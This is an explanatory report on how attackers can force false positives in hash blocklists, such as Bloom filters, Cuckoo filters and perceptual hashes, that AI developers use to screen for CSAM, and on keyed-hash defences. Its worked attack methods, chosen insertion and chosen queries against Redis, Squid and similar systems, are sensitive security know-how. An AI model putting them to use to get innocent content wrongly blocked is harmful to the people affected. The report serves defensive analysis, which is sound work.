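# False-positive attacks on the hash blocklists that AI developers use to screen content

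## Hash blocklists and how AI developers use them

A hash blocklist is a set of short fingerprints of forbidden material. A company checks new content against this list. AI developers use such lists mainly to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the files that people upload and in training data. The method lets a company recognise a known illegal picture without holding a copy of it. It is older than the present AI industry, and governments have come to expect online services to use it. In November 2026, the British minister for online safety told Parliament that Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends that relevant services use hash matching to detect known CSAM (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

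A blocklist can also produce false positives, blocking content that nobody meant to forbid. Cryptographers have studied false positives in Bloom filters and Cuckoo filters, two compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. They found that an attacker who chooses the inputs can make these errors far more common than the designer intended, and that a secret key in the hash function largely prevents this. Whether either finding applies to an AI developer's blocklist depends on how the developer stores and compares fingerprints.

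### Three ways of checking a list

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same input always gives the same digest. With a cryptographic hash function, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different digest. For example, one 256-bit hash function turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a digest that begins b89c551c. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a digest that begins 60983bb8.

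An exact-hash blocklist stores such digests in full. If the phrase about the fox is on the list, the check blocks that phrase and, for practical purposes, nothing else. The version with "cog" passes, and so does the original in capital letters unless the operator normalises text before hashing, for instance by making it all lower case. The same applies to images. Resizing a photograph of a bridge or saving it at a different quality produces a different file with an unrelated digest, so only a byte-for-byte copy matches.

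A Bloom filter saves space by not keeping the digests. It is an array of *m* bits, all zero at first, together with *k* hash functions that each map an item to one position in the array. Adding an item sets its *k* positions to 1. To check a new item, the software computes that item's *k* positions and reports a match if all of them hold a 1. A listed item therefore always matches. An unlisted item matches too if other entries happen to have set every one of its positions. For *N* entries and a target error rate *p*, the usual design takes

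m = −N ln p / (ln 2)² and k = (m/N) ln 2.

A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand uses ten hash functions and about 14.4 bits per entry, compared with 256 bits for a full digest. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate takes about 4.8 more bits per entry.

*Data Portraits* (2023) tested the formula with a Bloom filter built over the Pile, a large collection of AI training text. The designers aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On fragments of New York Times text that was new to the collection, the rate was 0.07%. The formula therefore held for newspaper articles written without the filter in mind.

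A Cuckoo filter performs the same check using a table of short fingerprints, each of which can be stored in one of two places. It allows deletions, unlike a plain Bloom filter, where clearing one entry's bits may also clear bits that other entries need. With either structure, the fox phrase and the original bridge file would match just as they do on an exact list, but a small fraction of unrelated phrases and files would match too.

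Perceptual hashes, by contrast, are digests designed to stay the same, or close, when a picture changes slightly. In a simplified example from Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), the software converts a photograph to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. The result for Ofcom's sample picture is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Functions in actual use produce longer strings, but many follow the same general steps.

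The software then measures the distance between the new hash and each listed one, often by counting the bits that differ. The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. A picture *x* matches a list *D* if some *h* in *D* satisfies d(H(x), h) ≤ ε, where *H* is the perceptual hash function, *d* the distance and ε the threshold. The operator chooses ε, and a larger value catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

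Allowing a small difference between hashes lets a blocklist match copies of a picture whose hashes are not identical. Meta publishes a 256-bit perceptual hash function called PDQ, and its test files include a harmless photograph of a bridge. A user of the code, eklann (2022), in *PDQ*, pointed out that the Java and C++ versions give hashes for that photograph that differ in 8 bits. An exact comparison would treat the two hashes as unrelated, while any threshold of eight bits or more would treat them as the same picture. This tolerance can also match different pictures. Ofcom explains that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Image hashes do not apply to typed text.

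### Errors of the hash and errors of the list

A false positive is an item that the check reports as a match although neither the item nor a near copy of it is in the set. The false-positive rate is the share of unlisted items for which this happens, and it depends on the kind of items tested. PDQ, for example, computes a quality score alongside each hash because pictures with few features, such as those with large areas of a single colour, are more likely to match by accident. A rate measured on holiday photographs would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for scanned forms.

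Many false positives come from collisions. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash or, for perceptual hashes, a pair of visibly different images whose hashes are within the match threshold. A collision is natural if nobody altered either input to produce it. Ofcom reproduces a natural collision between two dissimilar pictures from a public image collection, which have the same hash under NeuralHash, a function Apple developed to detect CSAM.

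A second preimage is a different input with the same hash as a *given* one. An attacker looking for a collision can choose both inputs, but one who wants an innocent file to match an existing blocklist entry must match a hash that someone else has fixed. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines resistance to both as meaning that finding such inputs is computationally infeasible, so no one could do it with a realistic amount of computing. Perceptual hash functions have no such guarantee. A Bloom filter can also wrongly match an innocent item without any collision between full digests, because several different entries may together have set all the positions that the filter checks for that item.

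These errors all come from the hash, but a blocklist can also flag content wrongly when the hash works correctly, because the matched entry should never have been on the list. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from companies and supplies them with hash lists. NCMEC hired an outside firm, Concentrix (2024), to check every unique image and video behind its list. Moderators reviewed each of the 538,922 items twice and identified 59 exceptions. Of these, 55 did not meet the federal legal definition of CSAM, including five cartoons. Two were damaged videos, and in the other two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

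That is about one entry in 9,000, which is low. But the share of entries that are wrong can differ from the share of matches that are wrong, and matches are what affect a company. One wrongly listed picture that circulates widely could cause more wrong blocks than thousands of obscure entries cause correct ones. The audit also did not test for collisions, since the moderators looked only at the listed files and not at other files that might match them. Few outsiders could repeat the audit, because in most cases the law forbids them to possess the files.

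One form of tampering falls between the two kinds of error. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, describes how someone might alter an item before it enters a database so that its hash collides with that of a chosen, innocent picture. The altered item may belong on the list by any reviewer's standard, but the innocent picture also matches it, which is a false positive under the definitions above.

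### What developers disclose

Developers disclose more about screening uploads than about other uses of hash blocklists. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching hashes against the vetted CSAM library of Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety software, and against CSAM that OpenAI's own child safety team has flagged. OpenAI also uses a machine-learning classifier from Thorn to look for abusive images that aren't yet on any list. The company reports every instance of CSAM to NCMEC and immediately bans the account.

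Anthropic checks images uploaded to its own services by comparing their hashes with databases of known CSAM, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Customers can also use its Claude models through other companies' platforms, where those companies maintain their own screening, according to Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025).

Anthropic is unusual in publishing how many of its reports came from each method. It sent NCMEC 15,079 reports from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), a classifier for new material produced 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. The company does not explain the remaining 254. The volume has grown quickly. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and later disclosed 5,005 for the second half. The 2026 figure counts reports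 rather than pieces of content, so it is not strictly comparable.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a larger total, 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, but does not divide it by method. OpenAI has explained that several reports may concern the same user or file. Neither company states how many files it screened or how many matches were wrong, so readers cannot use these figures to calculate a false-positive rate or a blocked-content rate (the share of all screened items that the filter stops, rightly or wrongly).

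Both companies also give guidance to developers who build products on their models. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers whose products handle pictures or video to consider perceptual hash matching. It recommends Thorn's Safer, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and, for video, YouTube's CSAI Match. It also recommends lists from NCMEC and a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* mentions Safer and the Internet Watch Foundation as options but doesn't require a particular vendor.

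Less has been published about how developers screen training data. The clearest statement is from Runway, which makes video-generation models. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes that the company uses hash matching, classifiers and language-model moderation to keep sexual content out of its training data. Runway also scans all content that users provide against databases of known CSAM. Its staff review everything the systems flag, and the company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. OpenAI states that it removes CSAM from training data but does not name the method. In May 2025, Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for training data with third parties. Amazon also scans its training data. After human review, it classed 99.60% of the 1,098,047 detections it reported for 2025 as false positives.

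Hash blocklists are poorly suited to screening a model's outputs, because a newly generated image is not on any list. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), a summary of an industry briefing, makes the general point that hash matching cannot identify material that nobody has hashed before. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes checks on both the images customers send to Amazon's model-hosting service and the images it returns, without naming the technique.

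Text outputs suit exact matching better. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has used a hashed list of words. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a research system, MemFree, that stores short runs of training text in a Bloom filter and prevents a language model from reproducing them. MemFree also blocks stock phrases of ten or more tokens (words or parts of words), such as the paper's example about the quick brown fox. The filter is working correctly in these cases because the phrase is in the training text, even though nobody wanted to forbid it.

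None of these developers says which hash function its upload check uses, what match threshold it applies, or what data structure holds the list. OpenAI's own matching is probably perceptual, judging by its advice to others, but the company does not confirm this. NCMEC's policy guide, *Briefly*, lists both cryptographic and perceptual hashing as effective measures, so developers could be using either. A list the size of the one Concentrix audited would take up about 17 megabytes at 256 bits an entry, so a company with a data centre has little reason to save space with a Bloom filter. A compact filter makes much more sense when the list covers every short phrase in a training set or has to fit on a user's own device.

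### What an adversary may be able to do

Attacks on these systems call for different powers, and an adversary may have one without the others.

The first is adding entries. Someone who can get selected items into the set can fill a filter so that it errs more often, which is a chosen-insertion attack, or can plant an entry to target one particular picture. Ofcom describes a common safeguard, a shared database that many organisations can query but only a few trusted ones can edit. This makes direct insertion difficult, but an indirect route may remain because companies also list material they find on their own services, some of which comes from users.

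An adversary who learns whether each input matched can use the result to choose the next one, a practice known as probing. Services differ in how they reveal a match. When Amazon's SageMaker service blocks an image sent to certain custom models, the customer receives an automated error message, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. At OpenAI, a match may lead to a banned account and a report to NCMEC, which makes each match risky for the person probing.

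In a chosen-query attack, the adversary selects inputs that the blocklist will wrongly match, without altering the list itself. This is far easier for an adversary who knows the hash function and can compute hashes privately. PDQ is public, but Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only to eligible organisations. Ofcom observes that many published attacks require a copy of the function or knowledge of at least one listed hash or image, so secrecy is a real defence. It adds that an adversary who can choose inputs and observe the outputs may still be able to infer how the function works.

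The fourth power, placing an input in someone else's traffic, gets less attention in work on data structures, where an error counts the same whoever it affects. On a content service, it determines who is harmed. An adversary who uploads a picture that falsely matches from a private account mostly harms that account. The harm reaches other people if the picture is on a public web page that a crawler collects for training, or in a document that someone else later gives to a chatbot. It can also reach a business whose product passes its customers' uploads to a model. OpenAI notifies developers when their users upload CSAM, and bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent pattern.

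Cryptographers give the adversary different combinations of these powers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lets the adversary choose queries based on earlier answers. In *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2022), the adversary can also insert items after the filter is in service and read its internal state.

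*The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters* demonstrates attacks on a web crawler, a spam filter and a proxy cache, and any blocklist that uses a Bloom filter is probably open to similar attacks. Filić and colleagues prove that a keyed hash, computed with a secret key so that outsiders cannot reproduce it, limits what the adversary can gain, with modest overhead. Exact-hash blocklists arguably need little repair, because a forged match would require a second preimage. Perceptual lists look both easier to attack and harder to repair. Their functions deliberately give similar pictures similar hashes, which an attacker can exploit, and a key that scrambled those similarities would also destroy the tolerance for small changes that led operators to choose the function. At Runway, staff check every flagged item before the company reports it, so a forged match should take some of a reviewer's time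 and go no further. Ofcom cautioned in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the attacks on perceptual hashing in the laboratory and that evidence on whether they would scale to real systems was lacking.

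## The case that compact filters fail when inputs are chosen

A Bloom filter's calculated error rate holds only if its entries and queries are chosen independently of its hash functions. Someone who chooses either with the hash functions in mind can cause far more errors than chance would. How many more depends on the kind of filter and on whether that person can add entries or only submit queries.

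### How a Bloom filter fills up

A very small filter might have ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions. To add the phrase about the fox, the software computes its two positions, say 3 and 6, and writes a 1 in each. The bridge photograph has positions 6 and 9. Position 6 already holds a 1, so adding the photograph changes only position 9. If someone then uploads a holiday photograph with positions 2 and 9, it is certainly not on the list, because position 2 holds a 0. If someone uploads a scanned form with positions 3 and 9, the filter reports a match even though nobody listed the form, because the phrase put a 1 in position 3 and the bridge photograph put a 1 in position 9.

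The overlap at position 6 helps to keep such errors down. Because of it, two entries have filled three positions instead of four, and the emptier the array, the fewer unlisted items match. In a full-sized filter with *m* positions, *k* hash functions and *N* entries, the software writes a 1 *Nk* times. If the positions are random, a particular one escapes every write with probability (1 − 1/m)^(Nk), which is very close to e^(−Nk/m). An unlisted item matches only if all *k* of its positions hold a 1, so the false-positive rate is about

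p = (1 − e^(−Nk/m))^k.

The usual choice of *k* leaves the array half full, and the rate is then (1/2)^k.

Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux worked out the worst case in *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters* (2015). Their attacker chooses entries that never overlap, so each one turns *k* zeros into ones. After *N* such entries, exactly *Nk* positions hold a 1 and the false-positive rate becomes

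p = (Nk/m)^k.

Suppose an operator builds a filter for 1,000 entries with seven hash functions. To be half full when it holds all 1,000, the filter needs about 10,100 positions. With ordinary entries, about 5,050 positions hold a 1, and the filter wrongly matches (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%, of unlisted items. If an attacker chooses the entries so that none of their positions overlap, 7,000 positions hold a 1 and the false-positive rate rises to 0.693^7, or about 7.7%. The filter would still hold no more entries than the operator planned for, so counting them would not reveal the problem.

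Chosen inputs can raise the error rate by a larger factor in stricter filters. The worst case multiplies the rate by (2 ln 2)^k, or about 1.39 for each of the k hash functions. For the filter above, that is a factor of ten. For a filter with ten hash functions, designed for one error in a thousand, the factor is 26, which raises the rate to about 2.6%.

All of this assumes that the attacker chooses every entry. Controlling only a few achieves very little. If the attacker chooses the last 1% of entries in the example, the false-positive rate rises from 0.78% to 0.82%. Choosing the last 10% raises it to 1.2%, and choosing the last third raises it to 2.8%. An attacker who can keep adding entries past the planned number can do much more damage. Tirmazi (2025) points out in *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* that m/k well-chosen entries fill every position, after which the filter matches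 everything. In the example, that takes about 1,440 chosen entries, compared with roughly 13,000 random ones.

A designer can plan for the worst case from the start. According to Kumar (2017), in *Security and Privacy of Hash-Based Software Applications*, the worst-case rate is lowest with m/(eN) hash functions, where *e* is about 2.718. The example filter would then use four hash functions instead of seven, which would raise its ordinary error rate from 0.8% to 1.1% but lower its worst case from 7.7% to 2.5%. That seems reasonable against an attacker who chooses entries, but it slightly helps one who only chooses queries, because more of their queries will match.

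### Choosing entries and choosing queries

To carry out a chosen-insertion attack, an attacker must be able to add entries to the filter. In the basic form, the attacker must also know the hash function, to tell which candidates would land on empty positions. Kumar's version also lets the attacker see the filter's state. An overfull array produces more false matches for everybody, so the attacker does not need to place anything in other people's traffic.

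The same attack can also target one innocent item. If the added entries together cover all of that item's positions, the item matches from then on. The overall error rate hardly moves, so an operator who monitored it would be unlikely to notice. In *Probabilistic Data Structures in the Wild*, Filić, Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated this on Redis, a widely used database that offers both Bloom and Cuckoo filters. They needed at most one insertion for each of the filter's hash functions.

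An attacker can carry out a chosen-query attack without being able to add entries to the filter. One who knows the hash function and has a copy of the filter can search for false matches quickly and privately. If *w* of the filter's *m* positions hold a 1 and it uses *k* hash functions, a random candidate matches with probability (w/m)^k, so the half-full filter with seven hash functions gives a false match for about one candidate in 128. An attacker with neither advantage can still find false matches by submitting candidates to the service. This takes the same number of attempts on average, but the service can see all of them.

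An attacker may also learn a filter's answers when the operator never meant to reveal them. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* describes a web proxy that uses a filter to record which pages are in its cache. A false positive makes the proxy search its disk for a page that isn't there. This search is slow, so an attacker who times the responses can learn what the filter answered. With enough of these answers, the attacker could make almost every request trigger a useless search and overload the proxy. Each false positive works only once, because the proxy then adds the missing page to its cache.

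A blocklist normally stays the same after a wrong match, so the same item can match repeatedly. *Bloom Filters Adaptivity and the Dictionary Problem* makes the general point that an adversary can push a filter's error rate towards 1 just by repeating false positives. One forged match may therefore be enough for an attacker who wants innocent content blocked. But only the chosen items are affected, so to harm other people, the attacker must also be able to place those items in their traffic.

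### Attacks on working software

*The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters* tested the theory on three programs. Scrapy is a web crawler that can use a filter to remember visited pages, and it skips a new page if the filter wrongly reports it as seen. Dablooms is a spam filter from the link-shortening company Bitly. Squid is a proxy cache, and neighbouring Squid servers exchange compact summaries of their contents. According to Kumar, chosen insertion worked against all three programs, and chosen queries worked against Scrapy and Squid. Dablooms allows deletions and was also vulnerable to an attack that used deletions.

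Of the three, Dablooms is the closest to a content blocklist, because a false positive marks an innocent link as spam. For Squid, Kumar lists four hash functions and an error rate of 9%. By the worst-case formula, a filter with those settings would reach an error rate of about 40% if an attacker chose every entry.

More recently, Filić and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the Redis database. They set up a Redis Bloom filter for 1,024 entries, with a target error rate of 2% and seven hash functions. Choosing entries to avoid overlap raised the expected error rate to about 11%. A version of the attack that needed about half as much computation reached 8%. The attacks were easier because Redis used a fast, non-cryptographic hash function from the MurmurHash family. Given a hash value, an attacker can quickly compute inputs that produce it.

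Tirmazi studied LevelDB and RocksDB, two storage engines that use Bloom filters to avoid unnecessary disk reads. An ordinary computer took about 11 seconds to find entries that would fill a small LevelDB filter of four kilobits. With badly degraded filters, searches for absent items took about twice as long in LevelDB and eight times as long in RocksDB. The searches still returned correct results, because the database checks the disk whenever the filter reports a match. If a blocklist relied on the filter alone, the same error would cause it to block a file wrongly.

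Ordinary filters do not inherently resist adversarial queries, although *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) argues that they do because their behaviour depends only on cryptographic hash functions. The argument may be fair as a comparison with learned filters, which use a machine-learning model to guess whether an item belongs to the set and which an attacker can study for patterns. But Redis, LevelDB and RocksDB do not use cryptographic hash functions in their filters. Even a cryptographic function, if it is public, stops an attacker from computing backwards but not from trying 128 candidates. The attacks worked on Squid even though it used MD5, which was designed as a cryptographic function.

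Keyed hashing would block the private search by using a hash function that outsiders cannot compute. Hiding the function may not be enough if the attacker can also delete entries. A counting Bloom filter supports deletion by replacing each bit with a small counter. Inserting an item adds one to each of its counters, and removing it subtracts one. *Pollution Attacks on Counting Bloom Filters for Black Box Adversaries* (Reviriego and Rottenstreich, 2020) describes two attacks on these filters in which the attacker only inserts, removes and looks up items, without knowing the hash functions or any other detail of the implementation.

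Filić, Kocher and colleagues explain in *Deletions and Dishonesty* that deletion helps an attacker, who can keep the entries that serve the attack and remove the rest. Although each insertion is unpredictable, the set that remains is far from random. They also prove that a keyed hash can keep the damage within practical limits even when users can delete items, provided the designer chooses the filter's parameters accordingly.

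The black-box attack needs someone who can insert and remove items many times. NCMEC removed 59 entries from its list after the Concentrix audit, and an operator using a plain Bloom filter would have to rebuild it to reflect such a change. But NCMEC made those removals itself, and nothing that AI developers have published suggests that a user could repeatedly add and remove entries on a CSAM list. The attack looks more relevant to a product that lets customers maintain their own lists inside a shared filter.

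### Why a Cuckoo filter fails differently

A Cuckoo filter is a table of buckets, each with room for *b* fingerprints of *f* bits. To add an item, the software computes its fingerprint and a first bucket. It then combines the first bucket's number with a hash of the fingerprint to get a second bucket, and stores the fingerprint in whichever bucket has room. If both are full, the software makes room by moving a stored fingerprint to its own alternative bucket, which may mean moving another one. It can do this without the original item because a fingerprint and its current bucket determine the other bucket. If there is still no room after a set number of moves, the insertion fails.

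The method adapts cuckoo hashing, an older technique in which each item also has two possible locations. As *Cuckoo Filter* (2016) explains, basic cuckoo hashing puts one item in each cell and works reliably only while the table is less than half full. Larger buckets allow denser packing, so a Cuckoo filter with four slots in each bucket can usually reach about 95% of its capacity before insertions start to fail.

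To check an item, the software compares its fingerprint with those in its two buckets, which is at most 2*b* comparisons. An unrelated fingerprint agrees by chance with probability 1/2^f. Even if every slot is full, the false-positive rate is therefore at most

p = 1 − (1 − 1/2^f)^(2b), or about 2b/2^f.

With four slots in each bucket, the ceiling on the false-positive rate is about 3.1% for 8-bit fingerprints, about 0.2% for 12-bit fingerprints and about 0.01% for 16-bit fingerprints. The calculation already assumes a full table, so an attacker cannot raise the ceiling by adding entries.

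Filić and colleagues state that pollution is not an attack on Cuckoo filters in the way it is on Bloom filters, because even an attacker with unlimited computation could not push the false-positive rate for a randomly chosen item above its bound. Flooding a Cuckoo filter instead stops it from accepting new entries. On Redis, they could disable all further insertions after adding far fewer items than the filter should have held. An operator whose filter was attacked this way would miss newly listed material but would not block more innocent content.

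However, when a Redis Cuckoo filter runs out of room, the software adds another table, and each lookup may then have to search all of them. The ceiling on the false-positive rate therefore rises in proportion to the number of tables. With four slots in each bucket and 8-bit fingerprints, ten tables would raise it from about 3% to about 31%, although the actual rate would come close to that only if the tables were nearly full. An operator who relies on the ceiling should fix the filter's size in advance.

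The false-positive ceiling also applies only to items picked without regard to the filter. In a full table with 8-bit fingerprints, roughly one random candidate in 32 matches, so a chosen-query attack is easy. An attacker who chooses what gets inserted can also make a particular item match. On Redis, adding a single item was enough to make a chosen innocent item match, because the two needed to share only a fingerprint and a bucket.

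Some researchers have tried to repair wrong matches as they occur by using adaptive Cuckoo filters, which change what they store after a false positive so that the same item does not match again. *Attacking Adaptive Cuckoo Filters* reports sequences of lookups that keep such a filter adapting without ever removing the false positives, and the attacker does not need to know how the filter works. *Support Optimality and Adaptive Cuckoo Filters* (2021) proves more generally that an adversary can obtain a constant false-positive rate against any space-efficient adaptive Cuckoo filter, meaning that the rate does not shrink towards zero however the designer sets the filter. The adversaries in both papers only make queries, so restricting who can edit the list would not help.

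### How far the attacks carry over to a blocklist

The strongest reason to expect the attacks to work on blocklists is that a blocklist is also a membership test. The software checks whether an uploaded file is in a set, just as Dablooms checks a link and Scrapy checks a page. The mathematics does not depend on what the entries represent. Operators of content filters also have more reason than most to expect hostile inputs.

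Developers tend to choose settings for average inputs. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux found that Bloom filter parameters were always calculated for the average case, and that developers shortened cryptographic digests without considering the consequences for security. Filić and colleagues observed in 2022 that performance guarantees across the wider field also typically assume benign inputs. When researchers reported attacks on Redis's data structures in April 2024, the company disputed that the structures should be analysed in adversarial settings at all, but agreed to consider random seeds, other hash functions and warnings in its documentation. The 0.07% error rate that *Data Portraits* measured on newspaper text is also an average. It covers accidental matches, so it doesn't indicate how often someone trying to trigger a match would succeed.

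A low error rate protects a filter less well against chosen inputs than against accidental matches. Kumar describes a list of about 14 million known safe files that NIST maintains for forensic investigators and that was distributed as a Bloom filter. Its calculated error rate was less than one in a billion, so an accidental match was very unlikely. However, someone who can compute the hashes privately would need about 1.2 billion attempts to find a false match, which is feasible. A false match on this list clears a file instead of blocking it, but the arithmetic would be the same for a list of forbidden files.

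For CSAM lists, flooding seems less dangerous than chosen queries. Some entries probably begin as user uploads, but people review what goes on the list, and an attacker would be unlikely to control even 1% of a list with hundreds of thousands of entries. In the worked example, controlling 1% changed the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Chosen queries are especially dangerous if the developer installs a compact filter on a user's own device, where the user can copy it.

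Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, shows how a blocklist can use short digests under these conditions. In the version Kumar describes, the browser stored only a 32-bit prefix of each 256-bit digest. The malware and phishing lists together held about 630,000 entries, so about one in 6,800 unlisted web addresses would match a stored prefix by chance. A person with a copy of the list could find such an address almost immediately. But when a prefix matched, the browser requested the full digests from Google and gave a warning only if one of them also matched, so a forged prefix match led only to one extra request.

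The argument for transfer applies only where a developer uses a compact filter or a short digest, and many blocklists need neither. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* notes that storing the whole set exactly leaves no false positives for an adversary to find but takes more memory. For a CSAM list on a server, the extra memory is small. A Bloom filter with an error rate of one in a thousand would save about 16 megabytes on a list the size of NCMEC's, and an attacker could then expect to find a false match in about a thousand tries.

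The argument largely does not apply to perceptual-hash lists, for another reason. An ordinary Bloom or Cuckoo filter can check for an exact match but cannot measure the distance between hashes. A service that accepts any hash within a match threshold has to compare each new hash with the listed ones, or use an index built for near matches. Either way, its false positives come mainly from the perceptual hash and the threshold, and the formulas for Bloom and Cuckoo filters do not predict how many there will be.

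## The case that a secret key repairs the problem

Chosen insertions and chosen queries are both easiest for someone who can compute a filter's hashes privately. A secret key prevents this. An outsider can still submit items and observe the answers, but those answers reveal almost nothing about an item that nobody has submitted yet.

### What a key changes

A secret key forces the attacker to submit every candidate to the service, where the operator can count them. Unlisted items still match by chance as often as before, about one in 128 for the half-full filter with seven hash functions. The key also makes chosen insertions far less effective, because an attacker who can't tell which bits an entry will set can't pick entries that avoid overlap. The false-positive rate of a filter at its planned size therefore stays near 0.8% instead of rising to 7.7%. The operator still has to limit the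 number of entries, because even random ones will eventually fill the array.

The security proofs apply only if the keyed hash is a pseudorandom function (PRF). This means that someone who lacks the key, but can choose inputs and see the outputs, cannot tell the function from a truly random one noticeably better than by guessing, even with as much computing as is realistic. Adding a secret seed to a fast hash function such as MurmurHash, which Redis used, does not by itself make it a PRF.

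Designers can replace the public hash functions with a pseudorandom function (PRF), or keep them and apply the PRF to each item first. The second option suits a hash list because a developer that receives only digests from NCMEC, not the pictures, can run each digest through its own PRF and store the result. Two companies with the same list but different keys would then have different accidental matches, so a false positive found at one would probably not work at the other. This approach applies to digests that must match exactly, not to perceptual hashes.

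A public salt, a random value that the software mixes into the hash but does not keep secret, gives weaker protection than a secret key. If the operator draws a new salt after the entries are fixed, an attacker cannot have chosen those entries to suit it. But an attacker who knows the salt and has a copy of the filter can still search for false matches privately. In *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments*, Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton (2019) found that adding salts or secret keys could make several structures provably secure with little overhead. Their findings for the traditional versions of these structures were largely negative. Whether an operator needs a salt or a secret key depends on what the attacker can see and when.

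### What the proofs establish

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, by Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev, describes the attack as a game. The attacker chooses all *n* entries on the list, and the operator builds a filter from them using fresh randomness. The attacker then makes up to *t* queries, choosing each one based on earlier answers, but cannot look inside the filter. At the end, the attacker must name an unlisted item they have not queried. The filter is (n, t, ε)-resilient if that item is a false positive with probability at most ε.

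The proposed solution is to scramble each item with a keyed permutation before storing or checking it. A permutation never maps two inputs to the same output, so the scrambling adds no collisions, and an ordinary filter can store and check the scrambled items. To someone without the key, the scrambled form of an item they have never submitted looks random. The item therefore matches about as often as a random one would, however cleverly they chose it.

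A filter of *m* bits grows to

m′ = m + λ,

where λ is the security parameter, in effect the length of the key. The error rate rises from ε to ε plus a negligible amount. For a list the size of the one Concentrix audited and an error rate of one in a thousand, the filter takes about 970,000 bytes, and a 128-bit key adds 16. Each check also needs one evaluation of the permutation. Naor and Yogev used the encryption standard AES, which most modern processors compute in hardware, and their version ran essentially as fast as insecure filters.

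Naor and Yogev also proved that a filter that saves memory can resist every efficient attacker only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without them, an attacker could work backwards from the filter's answers to an internal state that would produce those answers, then use that state to predict new false positives. This is true even if the filter varies its answers at random or changes its contents after each query. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but ordinary encryption already depends on them, so an operator takes on no unusual risk by assuming they do.

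A filter can do without this assumption if it uses more memory. Naor and Yogev describe one that withstands *t* queries from an attacker with unlimited computing power, using on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits. Even at one extra bit per query, protection against a billion queries would add 125 megabytes. That is about seven times the size of the full list of digests, so an operator with that much memory would do better to store the digests exactly.

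### A real filter and an ideal one

Naor and Yogev's attacker works against a fixed list and wins by finding a new false positive. Clayton and colleagues instead require the attacker to accumulate a certain number of errors. In 2022, Filić and colleagues took a more general approach for Bloom filters and Cuckoo filters that accept insertions but not deletions. They compared a real world, where the attacker deals with the actual filter, to an ideal world, where the attacker deals with a simulator that behaves as the filter would if nobody were trying to influence it.

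For a Bloom filter, the simulator keeps its own array and a record of what the attacker has inserted. When the attacker queries a new, unlisted item, the simulator picks *k* positions at random, regardless of the item. If all of them hold a 1, it reports a match and records the item so that it can give the same answer next time. The chance of a match depends only on how full the array is, so the attacker can't raise it by choosing which new item to query.

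The proof limits how different the two worlds can look to any attacker with a given amount of time and number of queries. If the chance of an unacceptable number of false positives is one in a million in the ideal world, and the two worlds differ by at most one in a million, then the chance in the real world is at most two in a million. The same limit applies to any other harm the attacker might try to cause, so the designer does not have to guess the attacker's aim. Filić and colleagues protected the familiar filters this way by replacing their hash functions with a PRF or composing them with one.

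Deletions complicate the comparison because an attacker can use them to select which entries remain. They can also cause false negatives, where a listed item stops matching because someone deleted an item that was never on the list. In *Deletions and Dishonesty*, Filić and colleagues therefore redefined the ideal world to allow for such selection. They calculated the highest probabilities of a false positive and of a failed insertion in that world, and used them to bound what an attacker could achieve against keyed Counting and Cuckoo filters. An operator can use these bounds to choose the filter's size. This seems a better basis for a public service than the usual average-case formula, but the operator must still keep the key secret.

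The proofs apply only to filters in which adding an item that already matches changes nothing. If the software stored another copy each time, a user could block further insertions by adding one item repeatedly, even if the filter used a secret key.

### Repeated false positives

The simulator in the ideal world stores its false positives and repeats them, so a filter can be as good as the ideal one and still match the same innocent item every time. Naor and Yogev's game requires an item that the attacker has not queried before, so it excludes these repeated matches, to which a blocklist is especially exposed.

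*Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem*, by Michael Bender and colleagues, addresses repeated queries. It calls a filter adaptive if every query for an unlisted item matches with probability at most ε, whatever the earlier answers were. An ordinary filter fails this test even when nobody is studying its answers. Someone who picks one unlisted item at random and submits it a thousand times will usually get no false positives, but with probability ε will get a thousand. The false-positive rate averages ε across items, as the designer promised, but for any one item it is either 0 or 100 percent.

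Bender and colleagues proved that no small filter can be adaptive by itself. An ordinary filter needs roughly log(1/ε) bits per entry, which does not depend on how long the list is. An adaptive one needs a total of at least the order of

min(n log n, n log log u)

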